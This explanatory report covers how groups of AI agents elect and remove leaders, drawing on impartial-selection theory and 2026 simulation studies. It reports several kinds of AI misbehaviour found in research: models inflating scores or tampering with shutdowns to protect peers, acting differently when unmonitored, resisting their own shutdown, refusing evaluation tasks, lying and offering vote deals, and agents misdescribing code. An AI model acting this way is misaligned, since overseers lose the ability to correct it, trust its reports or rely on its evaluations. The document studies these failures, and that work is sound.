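In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) studied elections in which members can support as many others as they like. They measured a rule by comparing its winners' votes with those of the most popular members. They found that no impartial rule without randomness can guarantee its winners any fixed fraction of the most popular members' votes, however small.

Suppose a rule must choose a single winner, A and B vote for each other, and nobody else votes. Any sensible rule picks one of them, say A. Now B withdraws its vote for A. Since B's own vote cannot affect B's chances, B must still lose. The rule therefore has to choose someone with no votes, although B has one.

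Alon and colleagues used an argument about odd and even numbers to prove that the problem remains even when the group keeps everyone except one member, as it would if seven systems voted on which of them to shut down. Any impartial rule that keeps six of the seven must remove some member, G, when nobody votes. If each of the other six can only support G or abstain, there are 2⁶, or 64, possible cases. In 63 of them, G is the only member with any support, so a sensible rule must keep it.

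None of the other six members can affect whether the rule keeps it. The cases in which the rule keeps one of these six therefore come in pairs that differ only in that member's vote, so their number is even. The rule keeps the seventh member in 63 cases, so the total for all seven members is odd. But the rule keeps six members in each of the 64 cases, so the total must be 384, which is even. Therefore, no rule can satisfy both conditions.

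To choose a leader, the software can randomly assign each member to one of two groups, then pick the winner from the first group by counting only the second group's votes. Nobody gains by voting dishonestly, because the members whose votes count cannot win.

The drawback is that good members often lose. The favourite has a one in two chance of being drawn as a candidate, and when it is, half of its supporters on average are voters. Multiplying the two gives a quarter, so the winner's expected number of votes is at least a quarter of the favourite's. Even a member that all the others support loses half the time, because the draw makes it a voter.

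Alon and colleagues also proved that no impartial rule for choosing a single winner can guarantee more than half the favourite's votes. Fischer and Klimm, in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, later found a randomised rule that reaches this limit. The loss shrinks when a group selects many winners, and Olckers and Walsh, who surveyed this research, emphasise that letting the number of winners vary also helps, but neither option is much use to a company that wants exactly one leader.

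Random splitting is also vulnerable to pacts. If two members promise before the draw to support each other, each improves its chance of winning. For seven members choosing one leader, Alon and colleagues' results imply that no rule immune to all such pacts could guarantee that the winner's expected number of votes is more than a sixth of the favourite's, while drawing lots guarantees a seventh.

Separating voters from candidates is simpler with AI systems than on most human committees. A company can start seven new evaluators at little cost and never allow them to be candidates. The evaluators might still favour a candidate from their own model family. The theory excludes that possibility because it assumes that members care only about their own success.

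### Electing a leader for a shared resource

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) also separates voters from candidates in AgentElect, a simulation built to test whether elections help groups of agents cooperate. The agents share a resource, such as the fish in a lake, that regrows after each harvest by a randomly chosen factor. If they take too much, the resource collapses and the simulation ends. Each agent aims for a large catch, but the group does best over time if all of them limit their harvests.

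A typical group had four voters and four candidates, and each simulation lasted at most six cycles. At the start of a cycle, each candidate wrote a plan for managing the resource. The voters read the plans in random order and cast one vote each. The candidate with the most votes won, even without a majority, and a random draw settled ties. The agents then decided privately how much to harvest. Only the leader saw what everyone had taken. It then wrote a report, and the whole group discussed what to do next.

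The researchers gave the candidates different values. Altruistic candidates put the group's reward above their own, while prosocial ones valued both. Individualistic candidates pursued their own reward, and competitive ones also tried to reduce everyone else's. The researchers did not assign any of these values to the voters. In some simulations they encouraged the agents to be honest in public statements, and in others they allowed them to deceive.

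Across 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 percent more in total and survived 128.6 percent longer than groups with no leader. The voters preferred candidates who would protect the resource. When one candidate of each type stood, the altruistic and prosocial candidates led with three to four votes per cycle, and the competitive candidate often received none.

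Much of this gain may have come from having any reasonable leader. Faulkner and colleagues also ran groups with one permanent leader, and groups that elected their leaders did only 16.7 percent better than those on total harvest and 35.5 percent better on survival. These averages combine very different results. With GPT-4o and honest agents, elected groups harvested about 179 units, compared with 221 under a permanent prosocial leader and 101 under a permanent competitive one. A person who knew which candidate was prosocial would have done better to appoint it and cancel the elections, so voting was useful mainly for avoiding a bad permanent leader.

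That protection depended on the candidates. In one set of GPT-4o groups, the researchers allowed deception and made three of the four candidates individualistic or competitive. These groups harvested about 122 units and survived 1.8 cycles, almost the same as leaderless groups, which harvested about 118 units and survived 1.9 cycles.

The elected and leaderless groups also had different kinds of members. Leaderless groups consisted entirely of neutral agents, while half of an eight-member elected group were candidates with strong values, who also harvested. Altruistic candidates usually took very little, which helps the resource survive no matter who wins. The experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of voting.

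The elected leader in AgentElect could not give binding orders. Its plan appeared in every agent's instructions, and it could criticise overharvesting in the discussion, but each agent chose its own harvest in private. In the honest GPT-4o groups with one candidate of each type, competitive candidates took an average of 11.5 units per cycle, when about 6 per agent was sustainable. AgentElect therefore tested whether a popular plan can persuade a group. The company's leader can give binding orders, so a mistaken vote there would do more damage than in the simulation.

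The voters also lacked the independence that the jury theorem requires. All the agents in a simulation used the same model, set to give its most probable answer each time, so four votes for the prosocial candidate may have provided little more evidence than one.

### Voting for the label

Mixing model families is the obvious way to make votes more independent, but it creates a problem if the agents know each other's families. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents to elect a leader who would speak for them to humans and relay humans' orders. The agents came from three to five open-weight families, including Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

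In each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice. An agent could vote for itself, and it won if it received at least 75 percent of the votes. If no agent won within 20 rounds, the group failed. The instructions offered no reward for supporting a relative, and there was no correct choice of leader.

When the agents could not see one another's families, the votes showed almost no division along family lines. The researchers looked for clusters of agents that adopted one another's votes and scored how closely these clusters matched the families, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match. The score was between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on the group, when the family names were hidden. It rose to between 0.24 and 0.53 when the agents could see them.

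Groups of 12 then needed an average of 10.5 rounds instead of 7.2 and produced about 80 percent more text. Their success rate fell from 99 to 86 percent, and the rate for groups of 25 fell from 99 to 84 percent. The threshold made such splits especially harmful. In a group of nine with three equal families, winning takes seven votes, so two families voting together fall one short.

About 60 percent of messages mentioned a model family when the labels were visible. One agent, a Qwen model that the researchers had falsely labelled Gpt, dropped its support for a candidate labelled Qwen. It wrote, "As a fellow Gpt agent, supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence."

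As their main control, the researchers gave agents false family labels. The factions followed these labels much more closely than the real families, which suggests that agents were responding mainly to the labels rather than to similar training or a familiar writing style. Arbitrary colour names such as "teal" and "coral" also divided the groups, so the effect does not depend on the reputation of any company's models. It persisted when the researchers removed Gemma from the groups or gave every model the same settings for generating text. They found a similar but stronger split in a second game, in which agents voted to remove one another.

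Any leader was acceptable in the basic game, so these results don't show that the factions chose worse leaders. A further experiment used GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and took the elected leader's answer as the group's. Showing the labels reduced the success rate from 82 to 75 percent in groups of nine and from 72 to 64 percent in groups of 12. A group failed if its leader was wrong or if it never elected one, so the drop combines poor choices with deadlock.

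One transcript does show how a group came to elect a poor leader. A Qwen agent that had the right answer voted for another Qwen agent that had the wrong one, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable". In the next round, two Qwen agents sent the voter the wrong answer, and it changed its mind. The group later elected the agent it had supported, by seven votes out of nine, and submitted the wrong answer. The jury theorem assumes that voters make mistakes independently, but here a word in their instructions linked their mistakes.

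Hiding the labels from the agents removes most of the effect, and the software that runs the group can still keep a record of each agent's real family. This may work less well with models that can recognise their own family without labels. Without them, the models in this study named their own family correctly only 35 percent of the time. They were fairly small open-weight models playing games written for the study, and nobody has repeated the test with the most capable commercial models.

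### Rules for those in power

An election decides who holds power, but other rules limit what the winner can do with it. Srinivasan and Patapati (2025), in *Democracy-in-Silico*, simulated a small state of 17 agents, including ten citizens, four legislators from different parties and a prime minister. DeepSeek-R1 played most of the roles. The researchers gave the agents traumatic pasts and hidden agendas, some of which included the belief that power is all that matters. They then put the state through a budget crisis and a water shortage.

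Software scored power-seeking by searching the agents' speeches, bills and media reports for language such as calls to silence the opposition or bypass the legislature. More serious statements added more to the score. With weak rules and open debate, the average score was 1.85. One legislator threatened, "Pass this bill, or I'll gut your districts' projects one by one". A charter that told legislators and the prime minister to put public welfare first and include minorities cut the score to 0.92. Adding an AI mediator, which summarised the arguments and suggested compromises, reduced it to 0.45. The number of policies enacted also rose from two to nine.

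Srinivasan and Patapati designed the simulation to compare winner-takes-all voting with proportional representation, but all three of their published scores come from winner-takes-all elections, so the results don't show which system is better. They also ran each version only a few times.

A more serious weakness of the measure is that a lower score may mean only that the agents used more acceptable words, not that they sought less power. The charter was a set of instructions added to the agents' prompts, and an agent told to respect minorities will naturally stop talking about silencing them. The company's leader could pass the same test by writing courteous messages while changing the evaluators' instructions. To detect that, the company would need to check how the leader used its permissions.

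The mediator was a different model, GPT-4o, and its role was fixed, which raises a further difficulty. In Srinivasan and Patapati's example, it proposed a temporary wealth tax with independent audits and an expiry date, so it helped decide what the legislators would vote on. A system in that position can influence every decision without being elected, and a vote on the leader would not remove it.

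## Voting to remove an AI system

Unlike an election, a removal vote begins with a claim that a particular system should go. In 2026, the startup Emergence and a researcher at Meta built separate simulations in which AI agents could vote to expel one another and software carried out the result. The agents seldom used this power, even in a simulated town where they committed hundreds of crimes. In the Meta researcher's simulation, the agents' votes depended heavily on whether the ballot showed that someone would leave immediately.

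### The parts of a binding vote

A removal vote needs a charge, a statement of what the system did wrong. In the company's case, the charge might be that the leader approved three purchases over the spending limit. Without a charge, four evaluators could vote the leader out for four different reasons, and nobody would know what to correct in the successor. The evaluators also need evidence, such as the purchase log, that they can check without relying on the accuser.

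A vote to remove an AI leader needs rules for who votes, what the voters read beforehand, whether the leader can vote, and how many votes are enough. Something outside the leader's control then has to carry out the result.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated world in which any agent could submit a proposal to the town hall to change the rules, create a new agent or remove an existing one. The founding constitution required verifiable proof for claims of progress, but it set no grounds for removing an agent and no standard of evidence for accusing one. A proposal passed if 70 percent of all agents supported it, and the proposer automatically counted as a supporter. An administrator, a language model that was not a resident of the world, then carried out the decision.

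Requiring 70 percent of all agents to support a removal is stricter than requiring 70 percent of the votes cast, because not voting has the same effect as voting no. If six of ten agents support a removal, one opposes it and three do not vote, the proposal has 86 percent of the votes cast but the support of only 60 percent of all agents, so it fails.

The rule also protects the accused more as the group shrinks, assuming that dead agents no longer count. With ten agents, removal takes seven votes, so if the accused votes against its own removal, seven of the other nine must agree. With five agents, removal takes four votes, so all the others must agree. With three, it takes all three votes, so the accused has a veto.

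### Five worlds with the same rules

Akkil and colleagues, who work for Emergence, ran five copies of this world for 15 days. Each began with the same ten characters, with the same names and roles. A different model played all ten in each of the first four worlds, and the fifth used a mixture of those models. Agents needed credits to recharge their energy. They earned credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on which deserved a reward. They could also punch one another, steal credits and set buildings on fire, although their instructions described these acts as crimes. Agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote at the town hall.

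The company's own summary, Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, gives the number of crimes in each world.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10, after about four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10, within seven days | 2 |

The crime counts are uncertain. The violations that Akkil and colleagues list for each agent in the mixed world add up to 237, not 352.

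The Gemini world shows that agents with the power to expel offenders may not use it. That world had the most reason to remove an agent, since its agents committed 683 crimes, and they voted on proposals regularly. But all ten agents were alive at the end, and no world gained a new agent, so the Gemini world cannot have removed any. Akkil and colleagues do not say whether its agents rejected proposals for removal or never made any.

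Even a well-supported charge against an agent may miss the cause of its misconduct. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions in their own world, but in only 0.4 percent in the mixed world. Kade, a character played by Claude, committed no crimes in the Claude world. In the mixed world, after a Gemini agent called Flora had burned Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. If an agent's surroundings provoke its misconduct, a replacement in the same surroundings may behave no better.

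The Claude world was peaceful. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 percent of the votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues class an approval rate above 85 percent as rubber-stamping. Angelo mistakenly reported all 332 as votes in favour in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026).

The counting rule may exaggerate this unanimity. In a world of ten agents, a proposal passed automatically once it had six votes besides the proposer's. Proposals received an average of 5.7 votes, so voting probably often ended before the last three agents voted, and the 98 percent figure would not reflect any objections they had. Still, only about seven of the 332 votes were against, although the agents were instructed not to vote for everything. Agents that agree this readily might also approve a poorly justified removal, but the agents in the Claude world never removed anyone.

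One removal attracted press attention because the agent itself voted for it. According to Emergence AI, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal after governance and relationships broke down, and described this in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". The news site Verdict reports that Mira also voted to remove its partner, whom SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* names as Flora. Verdict and SAN place the story in the mixed world, but a Romanian article, *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual*, places it in the Gemini world.

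The mixed world is easy to confuse with the Gemini world because every world had a Mira and a Flora, and both ran on Gemini in the mixed world. The survival figures suggest that the vote took place in the mixed world, which lost seven agents, while the Gemini world lost none. Akkil and colleagues do not mention the vote in their paper, and Emergence AI's summary omits the charge and the vote count. Mira and Flora committed 216 of the 237 crimes that the paper lists for the mixed world, which would have been ample grounds for removing them. But Emergence AI does not link the vote to those crimes, so the vote is weak evidence that agents can hold an offender to account.

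These findings come from one reported run per world. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and found similar overall outcomes, although the exact numbers varied. They also chose models partly for their low cost, and the companies' most capable models might behave differently.

### Accusations and evidence

Both accusations and the verdicts that reject them can be false. To look for lies, Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify all 70,489 actions in the five worlds. They then checked its 81 accusations of deception against the simulation's records of payments, votes and actions. The records confirmed 39 accusations, 14 were wrong, and 17 concerned claims that the records could not settle. The researchers set aside the other 11, which came from experiments in which Claude agents deliberately spread false claims to see how others would respond.

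Some of the classifier's mistakes would be dangerous in a removal vote, because it marked true reports of theft and arson as fabrications. In the Gemini world, for example, an agent complained that another agent, Anvil, had stolen five credits and committed arson. The records supported both claims, but the classifier labeled the complaint a fabrication. Voters who trusted the classifier could have removed the agent that made the complaint instead of Anvil.

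Counting accusations would also have been misleading. The classifier made 29 in the Claude world, but they came from only about six episodes, because an agent that told the same lie to five others received five flags. That world had no crimes but the most confirmed lies, 18, mostly from agents that begged for credits and claimed to have none when they still had some. A charge limited to the listed crimes would have covered none of these lies.

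Akkil and colleagues also looked for attempts to buy votes. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 explicit offers, but only two completed deals were confirmed in the records of all five worlds. In one, two agents exchanged votes without payment. The other was arguably not completed, because the agent that received credits for its vote returned them and publicly rejected the deal. The Grok world lasted only about four days, so its agents had little time to learn whom they could trust to keep a bargain.

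The episode mentioned earlier, in which agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" a peer, comes from Emergence World 2, Emergence's second experiment, released in September 2026. Barkley reported that it had seven worlds, run by models including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The researchers exposed the agents to shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. When agents believed that humans might end the experiment, they explored ways to survive deletion.

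Barkley does not say what the false information was or whether it was the reason for the vote. He also leaves out the vote count, the threshold, the models involved, the number of runs, and whether the administrator carried out the removal. The episode is a warning about unchecked accusations, but without these details readers cannot tell whether agents would often act on them or whether this was a single odd result.

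### Writing a removal into law

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studied removal votes in a simpler setting called GovSim-SelfGovern. Five agents fish in a shared lake for up to 12 rounds, as in the game that Faulkner and colleagues used to test elections. Each agent needs seven fish a round. After each catch, the remaining fish double in number up to the lake's capacity, so a full lake can supply half its capacity every round.

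Rehm tested three levels of hardship. In the easiest, the lake has a capacity of 100 and supplies 50 fish a round, well above the 35 that five agents need. In the second, the capacity gradually falls to 65 and the supply to 32.5, so the agents must save early to survive. In the harshest, the capacity falls to 56 and the supply to 28, which feeds exactly four agents. One agent must then leave or starve, unless the group has built up other reserves.

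The agents govern themselves by writing laws as short computer programs. After fishing and a discussion, each agent can propose a law that limits catches, moves savings between agents or removes a member. Software tests the law on a copy of the game. If the law breaks a basic rule, for example by creating resources from nothing, the agent that proposed it can revise it twice. The voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of immediate effects, including the name of any agent the law would remove. If a majority approves the law, it runs automatically every round until the group changes or repeals it.

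The procedure for voting to remove an agent has a ballot, a threshold and a reliable way to carry out the result. It doesn't require anyone to accuse the agent of wrongdoing, so an agent can be removed without having done anything wrong. One proposal would have removed agents according to their position in a list.

Rehm used eight models, five of them small or fast versions such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. Each model played each version of the game five times, making 40 games per version. When fish were plentiful, groups that could make laws lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75 percent of games, compared with 52.5 percent for groups that could only talk. If laws had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 3.5 percent of the time. However, Rehm made six comparisons of this kind, which makes it more likely that at least one would show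 such a difference by chance. A standard correction for this raises the figure to 21.1 percent, so the benefit of self-government may be due to chance.

In the harshest version, groups with laws succeeded in one game out of 40, and groups without laws never succeeded. The agents did propose removals. They made 2,171 valid proposals across all three versions, and 366 of these (16.9 percent) came with a preview that named a victim. Six of the 366 passed (1.6 percent), compared with 35.4 percent of proposals to limit catches. Voters had good reason to reject removals when the lake could feed everyone, but the pass rate was hardly higher in the harshest games, at two out of 118.

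Of those 118 proposals, 91 called for removing two or more agents at once, which was more than necessary because a healthy lake could feed four of the five. Only one of the 91 passed. Agents facing removal voted in favour 6 percent of the time, and those that would have stayed did so 18 percent of the time, so self-interest cannot fully explain the rejections.

Abolishing the vote would stop voters from blocking removals that a group needs, but it did not clearly help groups survive in Rehm's test. In another set of the harshest games, Rehm let a single agent act as dictator and enact laws alone. All 32 removal laws that the dictators proposed took effect, but only six of the 40 groups avoided starvation, compared with one in 40 under voting. The difference was not statistically significant even before any correction, and all six successes came from two of the eight models. The dictators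 also enacted slightly fewer laws per game than the voting groups did (3.27 compared with 3.73), so the test does not isolate the effect of removing the vote.

Two other changes each raised the success rate to 27.5 percent, or 11 games out of 40. One let the models reason at length before they proposed laws and voted, and the groups removed members in all 11 of those successes. The other started the group with 100 units in a common treasury, and all five agents survived in ten of those 11 successes. The two results are equal on Rehm's measure, which depends only on whether the group lasted and whether anyone starved, so a group that expels four members and keeps one scores as well as a group that keeps all five.

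Early removals may work better than late ones. All seven groups that removed a member in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until the second half of the game. But Rehm points out that groups able to act early may have been healthier anyway.

None of these agents led the others, and removing one was useful because fish were scarce, not because it had worked poorly. The company's evaluators would instead have to judge a leader's conduct and then fill its post, so Rehm's low pass rates cannot predict how often they would remove a bad leader. The treasury result does suggest that they should first ask whether the leader failed because it had too small a budget or too few agents.

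### What the voters see

Rehm also tested how the presentation of a removal affects the vote, using a law from one of the games. Once the fish stock falls below a certain level, the law removes agents too poor to survive. In one version, the stock was already below that level, so the law would remove an agent immediately, and the ballot named that agent. In the other, the law would remove nobody until a future crisis. Voters approved the immediate removal 8.3 percent of the time and the deferred one 54.7 percent.

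The summary of the deferred law mentioned the removal clause, and two thirds of voters referred to removal in their written reasons, so most voters had noticed it. Voters who saw the full program instead of the summary approved both versions less often but still favoured the deferred one, by 35.4 percent to 4.2 percent.

These two versions differ in both timing and naming, so Rehm ran a second test to separate them. It gave the following approval rates.

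| Timing of removal | Victim unnamed | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Deferred | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Deferring the law affected support more than naming the agent to be removed did. Naming mattered mainly when the voter was the one named. When the law was deferred, naming the voter cut the voter's support by 38.6 points, while naming another agent cut it by only 5.5.

A voter can reasonably accept the deferred law as a rule for emergencies and still oppose expelling an agent today, because the law removes an agent only if the stock falls to ten fish, which may never happen. In Rehm's full games, groups enacted 66 deferred removal laws, and a removal followed in only 24 cases.

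The company could agree on grounds for removal before it accuses any particular leader, because its evaluators might accept a rule that revokes a leader's powers after three purchases over the limit, yet hesitate to vote out the present leader for the same offence. But they might also approve the rule without working out whom it will affect.

Agents in the full games seem to have made that mistake with their own laws. Of 701 removal laws, 689 named no one and let the program choose whom to remove. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own proposal 85 percent of the time when the preview showed that the law would remove a peer, and 3 percent when the preview named Qwen itself. Seven of the eight models showed a gap in the same direction. The company avoids the most obvious form of this conflict because its leader cannot vote on its own removal.

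The instructions given to voters mattered too. In a further test, Rehm asked the same models to vote on a law that would remove one named agent, and added different notes to the ballot. In the harshest conditions, voters accepted their own removal 34 percent of the time without a note. A note praising sacrifice for the community raised this to 91 percent, and one telling voters to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5 percent. The first note was far from neutral, because it also promised that the group's survival would reward the sacrifice. Whoever writes the evaluators' instructions could therefore influence a removal as much as the evidence does.

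Another note to voters required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning before any removal. The proposed removal met none of these conditions. Across all levels of hardship, this note reduced support for removing a peer from 50 to 22.5 percent, so some votes still favoured a removal that violated the written standard. A note that the removed agent would not survive had less effect, lowering support to 39.6 percent.

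Rehm also measured how far false information could swing a removal vote, though only with one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash. Rehm used an automated search to find a message that would make the model approve a removal when the lake could feed everybody. The successful message was written as an official correction and falsely claimed that the lake could no longer support the group, that the victim had agreed to leave, and that the victim would receive support afterwards.

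On 40 new ballots, the model approved the removal three times after a neutral message and 37 times after the false correction, even though the ballot still stated that all five agents could survive. The search tailored the message to one small model, so this result is probably close to a worst case. But it shows why evaluators need to check a claim against records the accuser cannot edit, even when the claim appears to come from an official source.

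### From result to removal

A vote can pass without taking effect. In the mixed Emergence world, the surviving agents approved a proposal to create a new member called Lux. The administrator marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for its arrival, passing a welcome protocol and publishing a letter that said Lux would raise their number from three to four and improve their Byzantine fault tolerance. A group needs four members to tolerate one faulty member, so without Lux their fault tolerance did not improve.

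The same failure after a removal vote would be more serious, because the group might treat a dangerous leader as removed while the leader still held all its powers. The company should therefore not rely on the administrator's report that the work is done. After each vote, ordinary software can test whether the old leader's keys still work and whether the successor responds.

Agents also made false claims about vote results. In the mixed world, one agent announced that a proposal had passed, although the group had rejected it 37 hours earlier. Flora declared that a rejected article of the constitution was active. Agents could look up the status of proposals, but that protects a group only if its members check before they act.

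Rehm's system avoided the problem of an administrator failing to act, because the approved law was itself the program that ran. However, a program may not match its author's description. In the harshest ordinary games, only one law removed more than one named agent, and it passed by three votes to two. Its author, Claude Sonnet 4.5, described the selection as a fair lottery in a note inside the code, but the program ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. The preview correctly listed the four agents that would leave, including the author, and three of those four voted for the law. Of the 40 voting groups, only this one avoided starvation, with a single agent left.

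Previews are less useful for laws that keep running. In one of the games with longer reasoning, a law passed unanimously after a preview showed all five agents staying. One line of the program recalculated every agent's membership each round, and two rounds later it removed four of them without another vote. The company could avoid such surprises by requiring a new preview and a second vote whenever a standing rule is about to remove a system.

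## When an evaluator protects a failing peer

A removal vote can go wrong if the evaluators misreport what they read. In the company's case, an evaluator that gives a 6 to a file worth a 4 turns a vote to remove the leader into a vote to keep it, and the tally still looks normal. In 2026, computer scientists at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses reported that some leading models inflate scores in this way when a low score would mean another model's shutdown. They use the term peer-preservation for a model acting against its instructions to keep another model running. An independent team has reproduced the direction of the effect, but its size and cause remain uncertain, and the most quoted figure, 99 percent, does not measure scoring.

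### The scoring task

Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, and three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7). *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a later preprint from the same team, describes the set-up. The model works for a fictional company, OpenBrain, which asks it to score 20 responses from another agent and report the average. A policy document says the company will shut down any agent whose average falls below a threshold. The researchers chose responses poor enough that an honest report would lead to the peer's shutdown. No instruction asks the evaluator to protect the peer.

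The task came in three versions. The first used maths, science and factual questions, with a threshold of 80 percent. The second asked the evaluator to rate word associations for creativity, and the third used outputs connected with the colour red as a harmless stand-in for dangerous content. The researchers tested the last two at thresholds of both 80 and 90 percent. In a separate task, the evaluator graded a peer's finances from A to C. The accounts showed a loss, which warranted a C, the grade that triggered shutdown.

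The evaluator learned about its peer from a memory file describing 47 rounds of games the two had supposedly played over four weeks. A "good" peer had cooperated in nearly every round and had a trust score of 9.5 out of 10. A "neutral" peer scored 5.2, and a "bad" peer, which had usually betrayed the evaluator, scored 2.1. The games had nothing to do with the responses, so an honest evaluator would give all three peers the same marks.

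Evaluators also pass bad work by mistake, so the researchers ran a baseline in which the policy never mentioned shutdown. They counted only the difference between the two conditions as score inflation. Suppose an evaluator passes the failing peer in 30 of 50 runs when shutdown is at stake and in 20 of 50 when it is not. The pass rates are 60 and 40 percent, so the score inflation is 20 percentage points. That gap could be due to chance, because a difference at least this large would occur about 7 percent of the time if the threat had no effect.

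The subtraction also removes most ordinary self-preference, because by default the evaluator and its peer had the same family name (such as "Gemini Agent 1" and "Gemini Agent 2") in both conditions.

### What the 99 percent measures

All eight models protected peers in at least one of the ways the researchers tested. They protected cooperative peers more, but also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. This finding combines several behaviours, so it does not mean that every model inflated scores.

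Some models also interfered with the shutdown itself. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash did this for a good peer in 99.7 percent of trials, which is the source of the 99 percent figure. Gemini 3 Pro saved a peer's files from deletion in up to 97 percent of trials. Both figures are shares of trials, whereas score inflation is a difference between two shares, so they would not be comparable with it even for the same model.

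The models' written reasoning suggests that at least some inflated scores were deliberate. The researchers gave the models a scratchpad and told them nobody would monitor it. Gemini 3 Flash used it to weigh scoring accurately against protecting its peer. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct, and noted that this would raise the peer's score above the threshold.

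Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown. It called them "unethical" and "harmful" and argued that the peer deserved an appeal first. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that she did not know why this model objected openly while others acted covertly.

In another version of the task, which resembles a self-executing vote, the evaluator itself had to shut down the peer if the peer's score fell short. The researchers told some evaluators that people would review their decisions, and told others that no human was monitoring the process. In some cases, according to Kahn, a model appeared to grade accurately when it thought people were watching and fudged the scores when it thought they were not. But the monitored evaluators also read that the company would retrain or replace any that broke its policy, so the comparison cannot show whether the human reviewer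 or the threat kept them honest.

### Replications and follow-ups

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication on the forum LessWrong, repeated the tests on five of the eight models, running each combination of model, scenario and peer history 50 times. Evaluators again favoured their peers whatever the history, and more strongly when the peer had cooperated. The replication covered only behaviours whose original results were statistically significant, so it could not check the weaker or null results.

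The sizes were less stable. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got results that differed from their published ones when they reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged set-up. The replication team suspects that Google changed something behind the model's public interface. A company that rents its evaluators from a developer could have the same problem, because an evaluator may change between its test and its next vote.

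The replication also tested models beyond those in the original study. In the Qwen3.5 family, which ranges from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), smaller models generally protected peers more, though the trend was uneven. This counts against the view in anintent's blog post *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For* that the behaviour is inherent in highly capable models. More reasoning had no consistent effect on how often models saved a peer from deletion. The rate rose with reasoning effort in Gemini 3 Flash, fell in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and showed no clear pattern in the newer Kimi K3.

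Yang's follow-up at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, examined how the presence of a peer affects shutdown decisions. GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 faced these decisions in three conditions: evaluating themselves with no mention of a peer, evaluating themselves while knowing about a peer, and evaluating the peer.

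Knowing about a peer raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1 to 43 percent and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2 to 83 percent. These figures measure how often models protected themselves, not their peers. Potter and colleagues had found a similar but smaller effect in Gemini 3 Pro, which interfered with its own shutdown in 31 percent of trials with a peer and 1 percent without one. In their tests, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned that its shutdown would leave the peer without a partner. If the company's evaluators also vote on one another, their ties to their peers may make them harder to remove.

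Yang's four models responded in three ways: strategically overriding the instruction, refusing it on principle, or complying fully. At least one complied, so resistance is not universal even in scenarios that researchers build to provoke it.

### Why models might do it

Potter and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. According to Kahn, they list four possible explanations, which are role-play, patterns copied from training data, a concept of harm that safety training has stretched too far, and a genuine motive to preserve peers. Duke University's *I'm Sorry HAL, I Can't Say That* (2026) reports that the researchers consider two of these likely: models may have absorbed human instincts about loyalty, or may count deleting an AI partner as a harm.

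An evaluator may also pass a failing peer out of ordinary leniency. *OSReward* (2026) tested AI judges that decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. With no shutdown at stake, the judges wrongly accepted failures three times as often as they wrongly rejected successes. Constant leniency cannot explain score inflation, however, because it would raise the baseline equally and cancel out. GPT-5.2 was also one of the stricter judges in *OSReward*, yet Potter and colleagues include it among the models that protect peers.

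A threat of consequences could still make a judge more lenient, even towards an unfamiliar model. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three open-weight judges mark the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, and changed only a note about the consequences of the scores. When the note said that low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, the share of responses the judges marked as unsafe on the two safety benchmarks was an average of 2.6 percentage points lower.

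Sympathy for a threatened model is a poor explanation for this leniency. The judges also softened by 3.0 points when the note instead said that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. That note threatened no model and gave the judges a reason to be stricter, yet it also produced the largest single drop in the share of subtly harmful responses flagged, from 33.1 to 23.3 percent. The baseline had no note, so perhaps any extra warning would have changed the verdicts. Some of the change was an improvement, because the judges also raised fewer false alarms about safe responses.

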